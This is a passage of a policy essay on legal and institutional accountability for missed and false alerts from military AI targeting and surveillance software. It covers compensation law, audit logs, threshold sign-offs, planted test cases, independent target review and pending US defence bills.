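Under this approach, the verification failure in Minab would be enough to make the United States responsible, whatever any individual intended. But state responsibility differs from the strict liability that Crootof proposes. Many lawyers think an army that checked a target as well as it feasibly could, and was honestly mistaken, has broken no rule and owes nothing.

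Victims seldom receive compensation, even when they have the stronger legal argument. The commission in the Mekele case could rule only because both governments had consented. After an American warship shot down Iran Air flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, relying on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The case led to the 1996 settlement. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty, so Iran cannot rely on it for a claim over Minab.

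Individual families have even fewer options. American law allows people to sue the government for negligence, but not over combat in wartime or injuries abroad. A court in Tehran can award compensation to the pupils' families, but the United States is very unlikely to pay, and states are generally immune from each other's courts. Victims sometimes receive a voluntary payment without any admission of fault. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military offered $6,000 for each person killed.

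### What the law offers after a missed alert

Almost all of these rules concern what an attacker must do before attacking, so they have little bearing on a contact that nobody looked at. In a war, the submarine's crew are lawful targets, so the hostile patrol boat's crew might not break any law by killing them. The law of war also does not require the submariners' own navy to protect them.

The law of war gives a state some duties to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a state must, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas, move civilians away from such objectives and take other necessary precautions. The ICRC's study treats the core of these duties as customary law. If a city's air defence software ranks an incoming drone too low and nobody sounds the siren, the families in its path could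 argue that the state failed to take a feasible precaution. They would have to show that a better warning system was practically possible, because the failure alone would not prove a breach. Iran's decision to leave a school beside a naval compound raises a question under the same rule, although a breach by Iran would not release the United States from its duty to verify its targets.

For soldiers and sailors, the relevant law is mostly their own country's military code. American military law punishes a lookout who sleeps on duty, anyone who neglects their duties, and anyone who negligently puts a ship in danger. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent or recklessness, so an officer can face trial for a careless miss. A careless false alert that kills foreign civilians is not a war crime, but American military law can still punish it as neglect. Only the military can bring that charge, and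 the victims' families have no say in the decision.

The low standard can be unfair to the person nearest the disaster. In July 1945 a Japanese submarine sank the cruiser USS Indianapolis, and nearly 900 of its crew died. A court-martial convicted the captain, Charles McVay, of endangering the ship by failing to steer a zigzag course. The Navy had not told him what it knew about submarines along the route, and the Japanese commander testified that zigzagging would have made no difference. Congress declared in 2000 that McVay should be exonerated. A captain whose software ranked an attacker too low could be in a similar position if the navy had not told the captain about the classifier's known weaknesses.

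Whether the dead sailors' families can sue depends on the country. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), Britain's Supreme Court allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to take their claims towards trial. One group of claimants, whose case concerned a British tank that had fired on another, argued that the ministry should have supplied available equipment for telling friend from foe. The judges were wary of second-guessing decisions made in battle but more willing to examine choices about training and equipment made long before it. Most of the choices that led to the missed patrol boat were of the second kind, and some were made by civilian engineers, whom a court-martial cannot try.

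## Ways to make someone answerable before an error occurs

Criminal law rarely applies to the people whose early choices lead to a missed or false alert. An armed force can decide beforehand who will have to explain each choice, and can keep the evidence that person will need.

### What a log of clicks proves

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a submarine officer who must click to confirm each step, and software that logs every click and everything it displays. An investigator could therefore reconstruct what was on the screen when the officer asked for a closer analysis of a whaling boat.

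The times in such a log are better evidence that an officer didn't check a flag than that the officer did. If an officer approved a flag 0.4 seconds after it appeared, nobody examined the boat. If the approval took 40 seconds, the officer may have studied the picture or been doing something else. Compulsory clicks also become a habit. At the coastal station, three confirmations for each of 209 flags would come to 627 clicks a month. The log would be stronger evidence of a check if the officer had to type what the camera showed before the software revealed its label. At ten seconds a flag, that would take about 35 minutes a month.

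Missed alerts leave less evidence. The submarine's log would contain the label "fishing boat, 90%" and no click, so investigators couldn't tell from it whether the officer glanced at the boat. An object that the detector never found has no log entry, so investigators also need the raw images. Saving one 50-megabyte panorama a minute would take about four terabytes over a two-month patrol, which is easy to store.

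Filler calls this kind of record traceability and distinguishes it from accountability. In Filler's view, an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account but doesn't clear the commander. Someone still has to use that evidence. The American military presumably had records of the attack that maimed Barakat in Syria, since it reviewed the attack, but he never received an explanation. Approvals are also weak evidence. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

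Some evidence suggests that people make fewer errors with automation when they expect to have to explain themselves, an expectation that a log nobody reads would not create. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants followed fewer wrong prompts and overlooked fewer events that the automation had missed.

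### A name on the threshold

Before a patrol, one named officer could sign a page that lists the cut-off score, the expected number of errors of each kind, the assumed base rate and the number of contacts the watch can open. At the coastal station's lenient setting, the officer would be accepting about 1 miss and 200 false alerts a month. The officer would also be signing a statement that this setting makes sense for someone who thinks a miss is about 275 times as bad as a false alert.

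An officer could reasonably sign that if a flag only leads someone to look through a camera. If helicopters fire on whatever the software flags, nobody should sign it, because signing would mean accepting attacks on about 200 harmless boats a month.

This arrangement covers both missed and false alerts, but only those that depend on the threshold. It would not have covered the submarine's patrol boat, which no workable threshold would have flagged. To make someone answerable for that miss, an engineer would have to sign a second page listing the vessel types that are scarce in the training images.

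If +972 Magazine's account of Lavender is right, a sign-off rule would have forced whoever lowered the cut-off to write down how many more people the army would wrongly mark and why that was acceptable, though this might not have stopped them. People can also come to treat a signed number as permission to make that many errors, as Dorsey fears has happened with the casualty figures below which a strike needs no higher approval. The sign-off should therefore expire whenever the software, the waters being watched or the response to a flag changes.

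Nobody seems to have tested whether having one person sign off on alert thresholds reduces errors. The best argument for it is that it gives that person control and knowledge in advance, so they can't later say that the software or staffing determined the threshold.

### Saying what the software does not check

Crews also need to know what the absence of a flag means. A short statement could list the classifier's limits, for example that it can't recognise small patrol boats or that engineers tested it only in clear weather. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a similar sheet for AI models in general, with separate results for different conditions. A line stating that Maven did not check for outdated records might have corrected the Central Command staff who expected it to.

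*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case, describes a hypothetical commander who approves a strike because of flawed data about where civilians are. It suggests that the commander might have sought more intelligence if the system had emphasised the limits of that data. This is plausible, but in Mosier and Skitka's simulator study, on-screen reminders to verify the automation had no measurable effect on airline crews.

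A warning that is the same every day is easy to ignore, but a note beside one target reading "Last compared with a new image: nine years ago" gives a reason to check that target before the others. The U.S. Senate bill *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) would require AI-enabled weapon systems to give operators prompt feedback on the quality and sufficiency of their data.

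These statements help with known blind spots. They also divide responsibility fairly, because an engineer answers for leaving out a known weakness and an officer answers for ignoring a listed one. A supplier could abuse the practice by listing 60 pages of exclusions, which would protect the supplier without informing anyone.

### Looking for missed alerts

Finding missed alerts requires a separate search. In the coastal station example, 9,791 of the month's 10,000 contacts go unflagged, and one of those unflagged contacts is hostile. An officer who opens 500 of them at random has about a 5% chance of opening the hostile one. At half a minute each, the checks take a little over four hours.

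Finding no missed hostile vessels in a random sample is weak evidence that the software missed none. Even if the software had missed 57 instead of one, about one random sample in 20 would contain none of them.

Random checks are more useful for counting wrong labels of every kind. If 3% of labels are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about 15 mistakes, most of them harmless. Finding several coastguard cutters labelled as trawlers would reveal the submarine's problem before an enemy exploited it. Friendly patrol boats are especially useful for finding such errors because the navy already knows what they are.

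To find the hostile vessel itself, the officer should open the contacts that scored just below the threshold. The table uses the same bell curves as the original example. The last column assumes that the officer fails to recognise the vessel 30% of the time.

| How the officer spends 500 checks | Chance of opening the missed vessel | Chance of recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5% | 4% |
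| All just below the threshold | 68% | 48% |
| 400 just below the threshold, 100 at random | 63% | 44% |

The station's officers have time for about 1,790 extra checks. If they used all of them on contacts just below the threshold, their chance of checking the missed vessel would be about 94%, compared with 18% if they chose contacts at random.

These figures depend on the missed vessel having a middling score. The submarine's patrol boat had a very low score, so only random checks could have reached it. That is a good reason to keep the 100 random checks, which lose only about five percentage points. Checks made during the watch can prevent an attack, but by the end of the month they can only measure how often the software fails.

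### Planting known threats

Airports test screeners on threats that almost never occur by using software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they spotted them. A navy could similarly test its classifier on recordings of hostile boats. A submarine that meets one hostile boat a year would need 200 years to collect 200 real cases, but the navy could run 200 recordings through the classifier instead. If the classifier missed 20 of them, its true miss rate for boats like these would probably be between 6% and 15%.

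Planted contacts can test officers too. Labelling a harmless boat as hostile shows whether the officer actually checks flags, which a log of clicks cannot show. Frequent tests may also counteract people's tendency to overlook rare things. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced later misses.

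Planted test cases cover only threats someone has thought of, and engineers may tune the software to pass them. Officers may learn to recognise the fakes, or mistake a real attacker for a test. The system therefore has to reveal each test as soon as the officer responds, before anyone launches a helicopter, and the crew should stop the tests during a battle.

### A second look at targets

Independent review mainly prevents false alerts. No civilian-harm team reviewed the school in Minab before the attack. A rule could require that review and let the reviewer hold any target until a named superior overruled the objection in writing, so that someone was answerable for the decision whatever the outcome.

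Review works badly when everyone reads the same file. People looked at the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry. A reviewer who checked a recent image and searched the internet before opening the target file would have had a much better chance of finding the school.

Reviewers can also look for missed threats, but they need someone who is obliged to reply to them. After failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a small "devil's advocate" unit to argue against its own assessments. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned of a possible attack in the weeks before 7 October 2023, but senior officers did not act on the warnings.

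Palantir has automated part of the second look. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions Palantir added to Maven after Minab "re-review underlying intelligence" for inconsistencies and factors that would disqualify a target. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many records they examined or how many errors they missed, so there is no way to tell how well they work.

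Maven's functions for finding outdated records could also make people less careful. Suppose ten records on a target list are wrong, and human reviewers would find six while the software would find eight. If people keep checking and the two sets of misses are independent, about one error remains. If people stop checking, two remain. Either result is better than the four that people alone would leave, but staff who once expected, without good reason, that Maven would find outdated records would now have some reason to expect it. The Pentagon could test the functions by planting records it knows are wrong.

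Palantir's responsibility has changed too. After the attack, it said it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. But a company that supplies a tool for identifying them has to answer for how well the tool works, even if the government still answers for the records.

The software should at least require anyone who dismisses a warning to enter their name and a reason. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab. If that is true, better detection alone would not have saved the school.

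### Reporting near misses and paying for harm

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty. Aviation authorities waive some penalties to learn about errors that would otherwise stay secret.

A military voluntary reporting system could collect both missed and false alerts, including cases where an officer noticed a hostile boat that the software had ranked low. These reports can't show how often such misses happen, because officers can't report boats they never noticed. They also need to go to someone with a duty to respond. At Minab, an analyst recorded the changes, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database.

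The HALO Act would let personnel raise concerns about AI anonymously, but would withdraw confidentiality in cases of "significant misconduct". Though that exception is understandable, an officer who approved 40 flags without looking at them may stay silent because they do not know whether that counts.

A government can also set the rules and budget for compensation before an operation, so that families know where to apply and commanders know what a mistaken attack will cost. Compensation does little about missed alerts, and a budget doesn't ensure payment. Since 2020, Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments to harmed civilians, but the Pentagon has used little of it.

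### What governments require

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It requires the parts of the ministry that use AI to appoint a senior officer responsible for it and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The training case applies the policy to software that only advises and recommends independent examiners and continuous audits in realistic scenarios. The policy is binding within the ministry but gives outsiders no right to see the results.

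More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its signatories promise auditable methods, testing for well-defined uses, senior oversight of high-consequence applications and training that reduces automation bias. The promises are not legally binding, and no body checks whether states keep them.

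*Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that states should build responsibility into systems from the design stage onwards. The report is non-binding advice from the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert group that the Dutch government initiated.

In the United States, the main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only helps to plan missions or choose targets. The defence act for fiscal 2026 calls for a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI. Several proposals for 2027 go further:

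- The Senate committee's defence bill would create a central repository for incident reports, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Just Security adds that the bill covers AI used in targeting and would require training in how to question and override its output. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
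- The House bill comes closest to covering software that flags contacts. In its summary of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the committee describes new rules, including on auditability, for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. One analyst calls the extension to planning a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
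- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. This could include approving a threshold, if officials interpreted the phrase that way.

The HALO Act has the most detailed rules on records. It would require the military to keep target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after each attack. But these rules would not apply to systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. The bill's testing requirements still would. The submarine's classifier might therefore need no such records, while Maven would be harder to exempt because it also proposes weapons. The bill also defines an "unintended engagement" as force that harms people or objects nobody meant to target, which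 leaves out missed threats.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, but would allow a waiver if the system's error rate is no higher than a trained operator's and other conditions are met. A single error rate is a poor test, because software that never flags anything could pass it. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft also objects that the bill doesn't define "appropriate". The Senate's defence bill keeps the ban but drops the waiver.

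Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills covers reviews after strikes that AI contributed to, or the pace of AI-assisted operations. None of the proposals is law yet. Negotiators were still working on a joint defence bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain.

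### Delay, secrecy and defensive flagging

Most of these arrangements take little time during an operation, because crews can sign thresholds and run planted tests beforehand. Reviewing targets takes longer, and officers may object that they don't have the time, but a government that chooses when to start a war can wait for the review. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no time to wait, and the HALO Act exempts purely defensive systems from most of its rules when there is no time for individual approval and no deaths are foreseeable.

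Secrecy is a more serious problem, because publishing a list of the vessels that a navy's software fails to recognise would help the navy's enemies. The navy could still write the list and keep it secret. The HALO Act would let personnel with the right clearance audit the systems, and a government could tell the public that an audit took place without revealing the weaknesses. Secrecy is no reason to withhold the list from the officer on watch, who needs it most.

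Making people answerable for misses may also lead them to flag too many contacts. If the station's commander feared blame only for missed attackers, he or she would be tempted to switch from the lenient setting to one that catches 98% of them, even though each extra hostile vessel caught would come with about 1,000 more false alerts.

The sign-off page reduces this temptation because it records both kinds of error. Superiors also have to judge the commander by the reasons on the page, not just by whether an attack got through. If a navy dismisses a commander whose reasonable threshold let a boat through, the next one will learn to flag every trawler. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) found that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they must justify how they reached a decision, but tend to defend themselves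 when they have to answer only for the outcome.
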